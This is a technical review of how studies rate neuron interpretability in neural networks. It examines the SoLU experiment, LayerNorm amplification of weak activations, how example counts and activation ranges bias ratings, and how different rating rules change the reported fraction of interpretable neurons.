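The larger models, unlike the small ones, were too big for a single processor to hold a whole MLP layer's activations, so the team divided the neurons into blocks and applied the softmax and the LayerNorm within each block. Neurons in different blocks therefore don't suppress each other. The team saw no substantial effect on interpretability, but tested for one only informally.

Or there may be nothing to explain, given how few neurons lie behind the comparison.

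### What the LayerNorm may let through

The team itself raised the more serious objection, which applies at every model size. SoLU penalises features spread across many neurons by making their activations small, but LayerNorm rescales its input, so those activations may not stay small.

Suppose SoLU outputs (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0). With γ = 1 and β = 0, LayerNorm turns both this and (2, 2, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1), so the next part of the network receives the same signal in either case. A rater who looks at the activations before the LayerNorm sees 0.02 in the first case and 2 in the second, and an activation of 0.02 will never appear among a neuron's top examples.

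Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that SoLU models have an upper tier of features that have their own neurons and produce large activations, and a lower tier of features that remain spread over many neurons. When an upper-tier feature is present, it dominates the layer's output. When none is present, LayerNorm may amplify the lower-tier features enough for them to influence the model.

If so, SoLU could raise the fraction of neurons rated interpretable without making the layer as a whole easier to understand, because the features raters can't see would become even harder to study than in an ordinary model. The team worried that looking only at the SoLU activations would give a false sense of understanding everything. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many features that they couldn't before. That seems reasonable if the goal is to find and study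 particular features, but it gives less assurance that nothing important is missing.

Some evidence supports the suspicion. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed small activations and recovered when LayerNorm could restore them, although LayerNorm might also have helped in other ways, such as making training easier. The team also compared examples at different activation levels for neurons that seemed interpretable. Unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, especially among weak activations. An informal, unblinded count for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right" showed the same pattern. The team later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their top examples at all.

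Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues looked directly for the smuggled features in a one-layer SoLU model but did not find them (*Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the "Smearing" Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, 2023). They took the lowest 10% of activations at each position in a text, set the corresponding values after the LayerNorm to zero, and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. If weak activations carried important features, zeroing some of them should have had a large effect, but no such group stood out. They then looked for positions where the layer mattered a lot although no single neuron was especially active, and found that LayerNorm didn't amplify these more than others.

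This is only weak evidence against smuggling. The work came out of a hackathon, and the researchers warn that they hadn't checked it carefully. They used one tiny model and a small set of prompts, most of them written by ChatGPT. The first test is also poorly suited to the hypothesis, because if a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, each carries a very small part of it and its individual effect will look negligible. Bagiński and colleagues regard the question as unresolved.

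Later writers have often been less cautious. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says SoLU revealed that polysemantic activity returns through LayerNorm. It concludes that constraints on single layers may not remove the incentive for superposition, and that constraints on the whole network may work better. The conclusion may well be right, but the evidence from SoLU models is mostly the original team's observations.

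Where a model applies LayerNorm seems to affect its neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) studied the OPT family of language models and found that the 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons (neurons that never activate) and that its neurons, unlike those of the other models, were not selective for particular short phrases. It was also the only model that applied LayerNorm after its attention and MLP blocks. This is a single model, and its LayerNorm is in a different place from the one in SoLU models, but the result is a reason to take the LayerNorm-only control seriously and to wish it had included more neurons.

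### The missing replication

Neel Nanda (2023), in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, suggested repeating the experiment on small models and marked the task as one of the easiest on the list. Nanda, who had worked on the SoLU paper, had trained small language models with SoLU and with GELU and put the top examples for their neurons on a public website. He proposed looking at ten examples per neuron for a minute and comparing the fractions of neurons that seemed monosemantic. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the result, or any other replication with human raters.

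Some researchers took the finding as given. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a six-layer SoLU model to test an automatic method for describing neurons, on the grounds that such models have more neurons that represent a single feature. A companion paper, *N2G* (2023), scored descriptions for 50 random neurons from each layer and found that they generally got worse in deeper layers. Neither paper tests SoLU. *N2G* reports no scores for a comparable GELU model, and its test examples came from each neuron's top 20, so smuggled features would not have shown up there either.

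Other comparisons show that SoLU changes a network's internals, but don't show that people find those internals easier to interpret. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) joined the first part of one model to the last part of another, and found that a SoLU beginning with a GELU end gave consistently worse predictions than the reverse. The two kinds of model must therefore represent text differently. *Minor Interpretability Exploration 2* compared more than 20 activation functions in very small artificial networks and found that small changes to the function could greatly change the amount of superposition, with little effect on performance. This fits the idea that designers have some freedom to choose more interpretable networks, at least at that scale.

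### Later models built to be interpretable

Since 2022, researchers have built other networks with the same aim but have mostly used language models to rate the neurons. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people blindly rate neurons from both such a network and an ordinary one.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. They allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on any token and set the rest to exactly zero. With SoLU, small activations can still carry information because later rescaling amplifies them, but rescaling has no effect on zeros. This doesn't guarantee that the eight active neurons are monosemantic, so the researchers also checked whether they were.

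The team sampled 20 neurons at random and inspected examples at several levels of activation. All 20 had a specific subject, such as verbs of planning, loud noises, or the moral at the end of a story. This is an impressive result, although 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true share as low as 83%. The SoLU experiment was useful as a comparison because it was blinded and included neurons from an ordinary model. The team reports neither for this inspection.

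For the comparison with ordinary models, the language model GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons from each network. It wrote each description from the neuron's top examples, then used it to decide which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of the new examples did, so guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, and an ordinary model with equally good predictions scored 0.605. An ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 0.667, so having more neurons explains only a small part of the difference. These scores are average accuracies, not shares of interpretable neurons, so 0.866 can't be compared with SoLU's 60%.

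The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model that matched its predictions, whereas SoLU with LayerNorm needed no extra neurons. Perhaps a model simply needs more neurons to do without superposition. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each of its neurons mixed roughly 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. This is how superposition should look when a network has to fit many features into fewer neurons, although the experiment began with features that were already separate.

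A model can also be sparse in its weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights rather than neurons, in networks where training had set about 98–99% of the weights to zero. They had a language model describe when each remaining weight matters, then tested each description by removing the weight everywhere except where the description applied.

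Their results show how much a comparison can depend on the strictness of the check. When they scored descriptions on the same text that had produced them, 37% of weights passed in the most interpretable sparse model and 12% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. When they required descriptions to hold up reliably on new text, the figures fell to 15% and 0.4%, and the ratio between the models rose from about 3 to nearly 40. Lenient checks accept many bad descriptions in both models, which makes the models look more alike. If the same happened in the SoLU experiment, SoLU's real advantage could be larger than 25 points. But these results are for weights rather than neurons, and neither model shrinks unwanted activations the way SoLU does.

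Automated scores can also favour one design. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) compared a language model designed to be interpretable with GPT-2 on three such scores, and noted that one of them is biased towards sparse activations because it uses very short excerpts. This could favour most of these designs, since they work by making activations sparse. The choice of neurons can also favour one design. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) reports an average score of 0.829 for 430 image neurons, but after picking the 20 in each layer whose top images were most alike.

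Other studies test the model's neurons without descriptions. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used probes, small classifiers meant to detect a concept from the activations. It examined mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many separate MLPs, and found their neurons less polysemantic than those of ordinary models. Developers usually adopt this architecture to save computation, not to make neurons interpretable.

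People still rate parts of networks, sometimes blind, but for other comparisons. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two language models rated images for 100 random sparse autoencoder features without being told which method had generated the images. The study compared ways of visualizing a feature, so it applied every method to the same features.

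More often, researchers check an automated score against human judgments, then use the score to compare networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) asked paid workers on Mechanical Turk 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images looked more monosemantic. Their answers agreed with the study's automated score 79% of the time. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found correlations above 0.74 between its automated measures and human judgments, then used the measures to compare many image models. Vision transformers, and convolutional networks that were smaller or less accurate, usually scored as less interpretable.

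Using a score that has been checked against human ratings takes much less work than having people rate neurons from every network. But a score can agree with people on the neurons used to check it and still be misleading for a network with a different design. This could happen with SoLU. If the human ratings and the score are both based only on strong activations, they will agree, but both will miss whatever passes through in the weak ones.

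## How many examples raters see, and how strongly those examples activate the neuron

Elhage and colleagues' raters judged each neuron from about 20 snippets, all from the top of its activation range. Adding snippets makes the verdict depend less on luck, but if they all come from the top, the rater still learns nothing about what the neuron does when it fires weakly. Weak firing can make up most of a neuron's activity, as it does for the curve detector in InceptionV1.

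### What more examples change

Suppose that one theme accounts for a share p of a neuron's firings, and that a rater sees n random firings and always recognises the theme. If Elhage and colleagues' 80% rule applies to the n examples, the neuron passes with probability

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over whole numbers k from 0.8n to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. The chance of passing is then:

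| True share of firings that fit the theme | 5 examples (4 must fit) | 10 examples (8 must fit) | 20 examples (16 must fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 34% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 74% | 68% | 63% |
| 90% | 92% | 93% | 96% |

A neuron whose theme covers 60% of its firings should fail an 80% threshold, but it passes a third of the time when raters see only five examples. Showing them twenty nearly eliminates this error. More examples don't help when the theme covers exactly 80% of firings, because chance still determines whether the neuron passes.

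The number of examples can therefore change the reported fraction for the same network. If half of a layer's neurons have a 60% theme and the other half a 90% theme, a study will on average report 63% with five examples and 50% with 20. In practice, more examples also mean less time for each. Elhage and colleagues' raters spent 1–2 minutes per neuron, or three to six seconds per snippet.

Raters who see more examples are also more likely to notice a second meaning. If that meaning accounts for 5% of a neuron's firings, the chance that a random sample contains no example of it is 77% with five examples and 36% (0.95^20) with 20. It takes 59 examples to bring the chance below 5%. But noticing a second meaning this small rarely changes the verdict, because the 80% rule is designed to tolerate it. If the main theme covers the other 95% of firings, the neuron passes with 20 random examples more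 than 99% of the time.

All of this assumes that raters see a random sample of a neuron's firings, but top examples are chosen because they activate the neuron most strongly. If a neuron fires 100,000 times in a dataset, its top 20 examples are the strongest 0.02% of those firings, and its top 40 are still only the strongest 0.04%. A second meaning that activates the neuron less strongly can be missing from both sets, however common it is.

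Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. Their sparse autoencoder found a feature for Arabic script, and at least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to it. Yet they found only one neuron with any Arabic script in its top 20 examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so even 10,240 random tokens (20 for each neuron) would include about 13 in Arabic. The neuron that best tracks the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of that mixture. Someone who read the top 20 examples for every neuron would have almost no reason to suspect that the layer responds to Arabic.

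### The same neuron on different datasets

Which examples activate a neuron most strongly also depends on the dataset, as with neuron 221 of BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections based on Wikipedia, and online novels through the model, and took the ten from each dataset that activated the neuron most strongly.

They also built two controls. One used the top ten sentences for a random direction, which randomly weights all 768 coordinates of BERT's output vector instead of using a single coordinate. The other used ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which dataset the set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

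| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

A neuron's top sentences show patterns far more often than random sentences do. But the top sentences for random directions show patterns just as often, and those patterns cover just as many sentences. Finding a theme in a BERT neuron's top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a better unit of analysis than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. This may not hold for MLP neurons, but the SoLU experiment did not include random directions, so nobody knows what share of them would have passed its 80% rule.

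The team says that a neuron's label often changed dramatically from one dataset to another, but gives no percentage. The closest figure is an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, which doesn't measure how often labels changed, because a single set of ten sentences can contain more than one pattern. The number of neurons behind that average is also unclear. The paper reports 25 neurons, but its counts for the four datasets (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25, which suggests that 25 is the number of sentence sets, each from one dataset. Checking 25 neurons on all four datasets would have taken 100 sets.

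Based on the same counts, the dataset may affect the fraction of neurons judged interpretable as well as the labels they receive. Both annotators found a pattern in all 14 neuron sets from the Wikipedia-based collections, but in only six of the 11 from Quora and the novels. These samples are too small to estimate the size of the effect.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the changing labels to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, distinct enough for a linear classifier to tell the datasets apart, and sentences that lie close together tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction come from the edge of a region and are often close together, so they share a theme. Another dataset has different sentences at the edge of its region, with a different theme.

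Differences in activation strength may also explain some of the conflicting labels. The team compared the ten sentences from each of two datasets that most strongly activated the same neuron, and the ranges of activation overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one dataset must have activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other. Some conflicting labels could therefore describe different parts of one neuron's activation range.

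The same sentences can also recur across different neurons' top examples. The most unusual 1% of the Quora sentences fill 48% of all places in the neurons' top tens, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric fills 56 places. Different neurons can therefore end up with similar labels. The illusion persisted when the team left these outliers out, so they don't cause it.

The team also looked beyond the top ten sentences, sorting sentences into five bands by activation and counting how often common words appeared in each. Within any one dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, it did so in all four datasets, far more than expected by chance. So BERT's neurons carry some information that is consistent across datasets. A rater looking for a theme in ten sentences would probably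 miss it, because it consists of gradual changes in the frequency of words such as "can" and "is".

### What neurons do when they fire weakly

Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature shows how much the activation range can matter. Of all the tokens that activate it, 81% are in Arabic script, but the share is only 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5 (in the autoencoder's units). If a rater applies the 80% rule to 20 random examples, the feature passes almost every time when the examples come from the strong activations, about two times in three when they come from everywhere above zero, and practically never when they come from the weakest activations. The team chose this sparse autoencoder feature for its clarity, and an ordinary neuron would probably vary at least as much.

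For neurons, some of the earliest evidence comes from the SoLU paper. One of its authors took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they specify body parts, as in "left arm". He sorted about a thousand examples from across its activation range by whether they fit this interpretation. He found many weakly activating examples that had nothing to do with left or right, and these were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it.

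Elhage and colleagues described the count as informal and unblinded, but thought the effect too striking to be an artefact. The count covers one neuron, which they picked because it seemed interpretable. The raters in the main experiment saw activations from before the LayerNorm, where the problem was smaller, so the count doesn't show that they misjudged what they saw. But the rest of the network receives the values from after the LayerNorm, and "left and right" describes those less completely than the top examples suggest.

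The team later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. They wrote that top examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it activates strongly. They had hoped this would correlate with being monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least once researchers start optimizing for clean strong activations. They concluded that the measure is probably a poor guide for experiments that aim to design monosemantic models.

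The problem with optimization particularly affects comparisons between networks. In ordinary networks, neurons whose strongest activations share a clear theme may tend to have fewer unrelated weak activations. A design such as SoLU can make strong activations more coherent without doing the same for weaker ones, and the correlation then fails for the networks the study set out to test. The 25-point gain is good evidence that SoLU makes strong activations easier to understand, but weak evidence that its neurons are more often monosemantic over their whole range.

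The team still saw one use for top examples, since a clear theme among them may reveal a feature that the neuron represents more strongly than others. For later human ratings, Bricken and colleagues instead sampled from eleven intervals of the activation range.

More recent work also suggests that a neuron's strongest activations are worth studying separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that Gemma neurons score lower on a sorting test when the examples come from the full activation range, and they report that a neuron's broader activations form several coherent clusters. They also identified transcoder features that closely match a single neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, such a feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts and mostly when the neuron is highly active. The transcoder seems to keep the neuron's strong activations and discard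 much of the rest.

Weak activations may have meanings of their own. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined a Llama language model on news articles and found that, for selected neurons, examples from the bottom, middle and top of the activation range differed in meaning. In the neurons most important for a concept, different concepts had fairly separate ranges of activation, while in the least important ones the ranges overlapped heavily. If this is common, a rater who samples the whole range might call a neuron uninterpretable even though each part of its range has a simple description. However, the examples are qualitative and don't show how many neurons behave this way.

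Activation ranges can also extend below zero. Many current language models, including Gemma, Qwen and Llama, use gated MLP layers, in which neuron i has the activation

a_i = σ(g_i) · u_i

where g_i and u_i are two different weighted sums of the same input. Since u_i can be negative, the neuron can activate strongly in either direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that large positive and large negative activations respond to almost unrelated directions in the input, and they treat each neuron as two units for this reason. A study of such a model that ranks inputs from the highest activation down would never show raters the negative side.

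### How much weight weak activations deserve

An unrelated weak activation doesn't prove that a neuron has a second meaning. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) discusses a similar case, a feature that fires when the word "board" is about to be repeated from earlier in the text. Its strong activations fit this description well, but many weak ones don't appear to. The paper offers three possible explanations. The automatic check for "board" may have been too strict and rejected some looser examples of the same pattern. The autoencoder may have had too few features, so it represented missing ones by combining those it had. Or the model itself may store features in superposition, in which case some weak, unrelated activity is normal.

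The first and third explanations also apply to neurons. If the rater's description is too strict, the neuron is more interpretable than it looks. If the weak activity is interference from features that mainly use other neurons, the neuron is literally polysemantic, but that activity may have little effect on the rest of the network.

Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they have larger effects on the model's predictions. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. They admit that the argument is partly conjecture for larger models. Weak activations are also usually much more common, so their effects can add up.

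Strongly activating examples are a sensible place to look for a neuron's main function, but they give almost no assurance that the neuron does nothing else.

### Inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron

Sampling the whole activation range still leaves out inputs that don't activate the neuron. Elhage and colleagues' raters saw these only when they occurred in the same snippet as a strong activation. The team warned that a neuron might fire on only some instances of the pattern a rater had in mind, and that the rater wouldn't notice.

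One SoLU neuron responds to numbers only when they count people. A hurried rater might write "numbers", which explains every highlighted token, and mark the neuron as interpretable. If a snippet also contains an unshaded price or date, the rater could notice the mistake. Unshaded tokens are less useful for checking a pattern such as "text about music", because everything in the snippet may fit it.

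In this example, the raters' description is wrong, but their verdict that the neuron is interpretable is right because a better description exists. But another neuron might fire on an arbitrary half of all numbers, following no rule that a person could state. Its top examples would look just as consistent, so raters who see only positive examples would call it interpretable too, and the study would overstate the fraction of interpretable neurons.

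In their comparison of evaluation metrics, Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well this kind of check catches bad labels. They took labels for neurons in image and language models and added random inputs until each label covered twice as many. Recall, which is in effect what a rater of top examples measures, never fell, while precision fell for 99.8% of neurons. When they instead removed half of the inputs each label covered, recall fell for 98.7% of neurons. Rating top examples is therefore a good way to catch a label that misses part of what they contain, but it can't catch one that is too broad.

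Adding a few random inputs to the display often fails to expose a label that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a common method that mixes 25 inputs from the strongest 0.2% with 25 random ones and scores a label by its correlation with the activations. The method penalized over-broad labels only 60% of the time, compared with 99.9% when they computed the same correlation on uniformly sampled inputs. This is because random inputs seldom fit the label. If a label fits 1% of inputs, there is a 78% chance that none of the 25 random inputs fit it, in which case they can't show whether the neuron ignores such inputs.

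Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in the automated score behind their 300 GPT-4 descriptions. The score used five top-activating examples and five random ones. A description can be wrong about half of the inputs it covers and still be very likely to get a perfect score.

Raters thus need inputs that fit the description but might not activate the neuron, and a study can select those only once it has a description. A study could have raters write one from the top examples and then test it on new inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues did the testing step in their crowdsourced study, using machine-written descriptions of image neurons. They used a vision-language model to estimate how likely each image was to contain the described concept. They then sampled images according to the product of the activation's distance from its average and the estimate's distance from its average. An image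 that clearly fits the description can be selected even if the neuron does not activate, because the image's estimate is so far from average.

This sampling method needed about one-thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. Evaluating a description with 90 images and two raters per image costs $0.72, while having three people label every image in the dataset would cost around $600.

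The descriptions did poorly by this standard. For 100 random neurons from each of two image models, the best of five description methods reached average correlations of 0.18 and 0.15 between the neuron's activation and the raters' judgments of whether the concept was present. A correlation of 0.18 means the description accounts for about 3% of the variation in activation. These figures somewhat understate the quality of the descriptions, because the raters made mistakes and a yes-or-no label can't closely track a graded activation. Correcting the raters' answers with the vision-language model's estimates raised the correlations to 0.21 and 0.24, which are still low.

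The best method was the only one of the five that fits its descriptions to the whole activation range. The team thought several of the others did worse because they rely on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific for the weaker ones. A label based on top examples can be both too narrow and too broad. For example, someone might write "dogs" for a neuron that fires strongly on black dogs and weakly on other dark animals. That label leaves out the other dark animals and wrongly includes white dogs.

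## How the rating rule changes the reported fraction

Two raters who see the same examples and notice the same themes can still disagree about whether a neuron is interpretable if they follow different rules. A rating rule sets how many examples a theme must cover, whether a neuron may have several themes, and what kind of theme counts.

The threshold alone can change the reported fraction several times over. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), people judged whether feature visualizations for neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, looked like familiar objects. In a late hidden layer, fc6, 21.0% of the answers were yes, but only 3.1% of the neurons reached 80% yes answers. Both figures come from the same network, images and people. Most of the yes answers went to neurons below the 80% threshold, which averaged at least 18% yes if every neuron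 received the same number of answers.

### Counting any pattern that recurs

One of the most lenient rules comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treat an MLP layer as a memory. The weights into neuron i form a "key" k_i, the weights out of it form a "value" v_i, and the layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ ReLU(x · k_i) v_i

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The better the input x matches a neuron's key, the more of its value the neuron adds to the output. When the paper describes what triggers a key, it is describing what activates a neuron.

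The team studied a language model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, trained on Wikipedia articles, and chose ten random neurons per layer, 160 in all. Their examples were prefixes, meaning the start of a sentence up to some word. For example, the prefixes of "The cat sat" are "The", "The cat" and "The cat sat". For each neuron, the team computed its activation on every prefix in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most.

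Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns, with one student per neuron. They listed every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes and recorded which prefixes contained it. They also labelled each pattern "shallow" (such as a repeated word) or "semantic" (such as a shared topic).

The raters found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 per neuron on average. Depending on the layer, 65–80% of the prefixes contained at least one of the patterns.

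Finding patterns in all 160 sampled neurons implies that at least 98% of the model's neurons would pass, allowing for sampling error. But this rule is very hard to fail, because a pattern needs to cover only 12% of the examples and the rest can have nothing in common.

Geva and colleagues required a pattern to appear in at least three sentences because they thought it was unlikely to recur that often in random ones. A control by Bolukbasi and colleagues suggests otherwise. With the same minimum, at least one annotator found a pattern in 52% of the random sets, which had only ten sentences each.

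With 25 sentences, chance patterns should be even more common. Suppose a theme occurs in 2% of all sentences. It appears at least three times in 0.09% of random sets of ten and in 1.3% of random sets of 25. But a rater will accept any theme. If there are 50 independent themes this common, at least one appears three or more times in about 4% of the sets of ten and 49% of the sets of 25. A fixed minimum becomes easier to meet by chance as raters see more examples, whereas a percentage threshold doesn't.

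Chance probably can't explain the whole result, though, because it would have to produce several patterns per neuron that together cover at least two thirds of the prefixes. The team also ran a test that didn't depend on people spotting patterns. For 1,600 neurons, they removed single words or word pieces from each neuron's top 50 prefixes and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last word or word piece changed the activation less in the upper layers. This fits the students' labels, in which shallow patterns, often a shared last word, were more common in layers 1–9 and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10–16.

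The neurons do seem to respond to recognisable things, but the 100% figure is little evidence of how many respond to just one. If no prefix belonged to two patterns, the average pattern would cover only about five of the 25 prefixes. But patterns could overlap, and they could also describe the same subject in different ways, so an average of 3.6 patterns doesn't mean 3.6 unrelated subjects. For example, one neuron in layer 6 responds to military text that ends in "base" or "bases", which the paper labels as both shallow and semantic.

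The rule suited the team's purpose of learning what sorts of patterns the layers detect. It would be nearly useless for comparing networks, because almost every neuron passes. The students' records would be more useful for that than the verdicts, because anyone who had them could apply a stricter rule, such as counting only neurons with one pattern in at least 20 of the 25 prefixes.

### Requiring one theme to cover most examples

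Under Elhage and colleagues' rule, a neuron passes only if a single theme explains at least 80% of its strongest firings. A theme found in three of 25 examples is not enough, and a second theme doesn't count. About 35% of neurons in their ordinary models passed.

The rule leaves raters to decide how broad a theme may be and which firings are among "the strongest". Elhage and colleagues' three annotators used the same written rule, but one marked about 20% of the ordinary models' neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%. Each marked about 60% of the SoLU neurons. When the team discussed the difference after the blinding had ended, they thought that the first annotator had set a higher bar and had been less willing to ignore small activations. They hesitated to draw strong conclusions from one person's ratings.

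Researchers can also lower the threshold, or give raters a description to check instead of asking them to find one. *Network Dissection* (2017) did both for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images for each neuron, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of them. That means at least eight images, whereas an 80% rule would require 12. The phrases came from people who had labelled the neurons for an earlier study, and the researchers counted a neuron as interpretable if the new raters agreed with its phrase.

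By this rule, 882 of the 1,376 neurons (64%) in AlexNet's five convolutional layers were interpretable. The share was lowest in the second layer, at 49%, and highest in the fifth, at 76%. When the phrases were judged again, 76% to 91% of those that had passed did so again, depending on the layer. Requiring phrases to pass both times would have reduced the overall share from 64% to about 53%.

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* found consistently interpretable images for fewer than 5% of fifth-layer neurons, compared with 76% in *Network Dissection*. A texture such as "stripes" could pass in *Network Dissection* if the phrase fitted, but the later study asked for a familiar object. The studies also used different training data, and raters saw photographs in one and synthesized images in the other, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the rating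 rule.

A visualization that looks like an object also doesn't prove that the neuron detects it. People who saw the visualization of neuron 183 in that layer labelled it "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". A rule based on average activations would have given this neuron a different label from a rule based on its top image.

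### Scoring neurons out of 14

Bricken and colleagues replaced the yes/no verdict with a score in their 2023 study of a one-layer language model. They wanted to rate the neurons and sparse autoencoder features of its MLP layer over their whole activation range, and to check whether each one's effect on the output fitted its interpretation. This check is fairly easy in a one-layer model. For example, a feature for DNA sequences makes tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC" more likely.

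The rater first forms an interpretation, using examples from all parts of the activation range and the list of next tokens that the neuron or feature makes more likely. The rater then gives points for the following:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted next tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from the effects of those that do | 0–1 |
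| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The items add up to 15, but the highest possible score is 14. The one-point item applies only when some of the promoted tokens don't fit, and in that case the item before it can't receive full marks.

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, did all the scoring without knowing whether he was looking at a neuron or a feature. The team divided each activation range, from zero to the maximum, into eleven equal intervals and sampled from these. Jermyn scored each sampled interval separately, but against an interpretation of the whole neuron or feature. He scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features, or about 2.5 each.

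The median neuron scored 0, and the median feature interval scored 12. The team considered features scoring above 8 "quite interpretable", but called this cutoff very subjective. They said a median of 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't even form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. Interpretations fit the higher intervals of the features better than the lower ones.

No reasonable change to the rubric would reverse a difference of 12 points out of 14. But the rubric has some odd properties that make the absolute scores harder to interpret.

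Only the item for highlighted tokens concerns the interval itself. The items for the interpretation, its specificity and the promoted next tokens concern the neuron or feature as a whole. If the rater also keeps the same confidence throughout, an interval in which no token fits can still score 9 out of 14, which is above the team's cutoff. A score of 12 is more informative because it requires at least three of the five points for highlighted tokens.

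Scores near the bottom of the rubric aren't evenly spaced. A rater who has no interpretation has nothing to compare the tokens with, so every item gets 0, while a neuron with a weak but recognisable theme might get 5 or 6. The rubric therefore works partly as a yes/no test of whether the rater found an interpretation, with a score for the neurons that pass.

Evenly spaced intervals also give strong activations much more influence than weighting by frequency would, because most activations are usually weak. Suppose that 90% of a feature's activations fall in the lowest interval, which scores 2, and that the other ten intervals score 12 each. Across the intervals, the median score is 12 and the mean is 11.1, but the mean weighted by frequency is 3.0.

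*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticises the use of evenly spaced activation intervals in the 2024 paper that applied the method to a much larger model. It contrasts them with deciles, which divide the activations into ten equal-sized groups, and suggests stating what fraction of the activations each interval contains. Even spacing is reasonable if strong activations matter more to the model's output, as the team argues. But a median of 12 over evenly spaced intervals doesn't mean that a typical activation fits the interpretation.

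The choice of features also affects the result. The team left out 11% of the autoencoder's 4,096 features: 168 that never activated on 100 million examples, and 292 that activated on fewer than one in a million and behaved unusually in other ways. The team thought the very rare features were an artefact of training the autoencoder and found that almost none of them were interpretable. Leaving them out makes sense for studying the rest, but "the median feature" then refers to the median of the remaining 89%.

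### Scores for a network with random weights

A clear theme might come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their trained model. The shuffled model had the same individual weights but none of the structure from training. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and rated the resulting features.

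The human scores fell into two clusters. One was at 0, where the trained model's typical neuron also scored, and the other was above 0 but below the scores of the trained model's features.

The team's automated ratings, in which the language model Claude wrote and tested the descriptions, suggest what the clusters contain. Many features of the shuffled model responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Even their weakest activations were on that token, which made them cleaner than the trained model's single-token features. The team couldn't make much sense of other features, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as some of the tokens in computer code. Claude scored these about as low as it scored the trained model's neurons.

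Random weights can produce single-token features because each token enters the network as a different vector, and random weights are unlikely to turn two different vectors into the same activations. An autoencoder can then recover which token the network received, even though the network has learned nothing about it.

These features lose points on the human rubric only because their effects on the next token make no sense. With full marks on everything else, such a feature would score

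3 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 11

That is one point below the median for the trained model's feature intervals and well above the cutoff of 8, so a feature can count as "quite interpretable" even if its network has learned nothing.

A feature that fires only on "span" would also pass the 80% rule, because a single word counts as a theme, and Geva and colleagues' rule, which accepts shallow patterns. When Claude used its descriptions to predict where features activate, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's.

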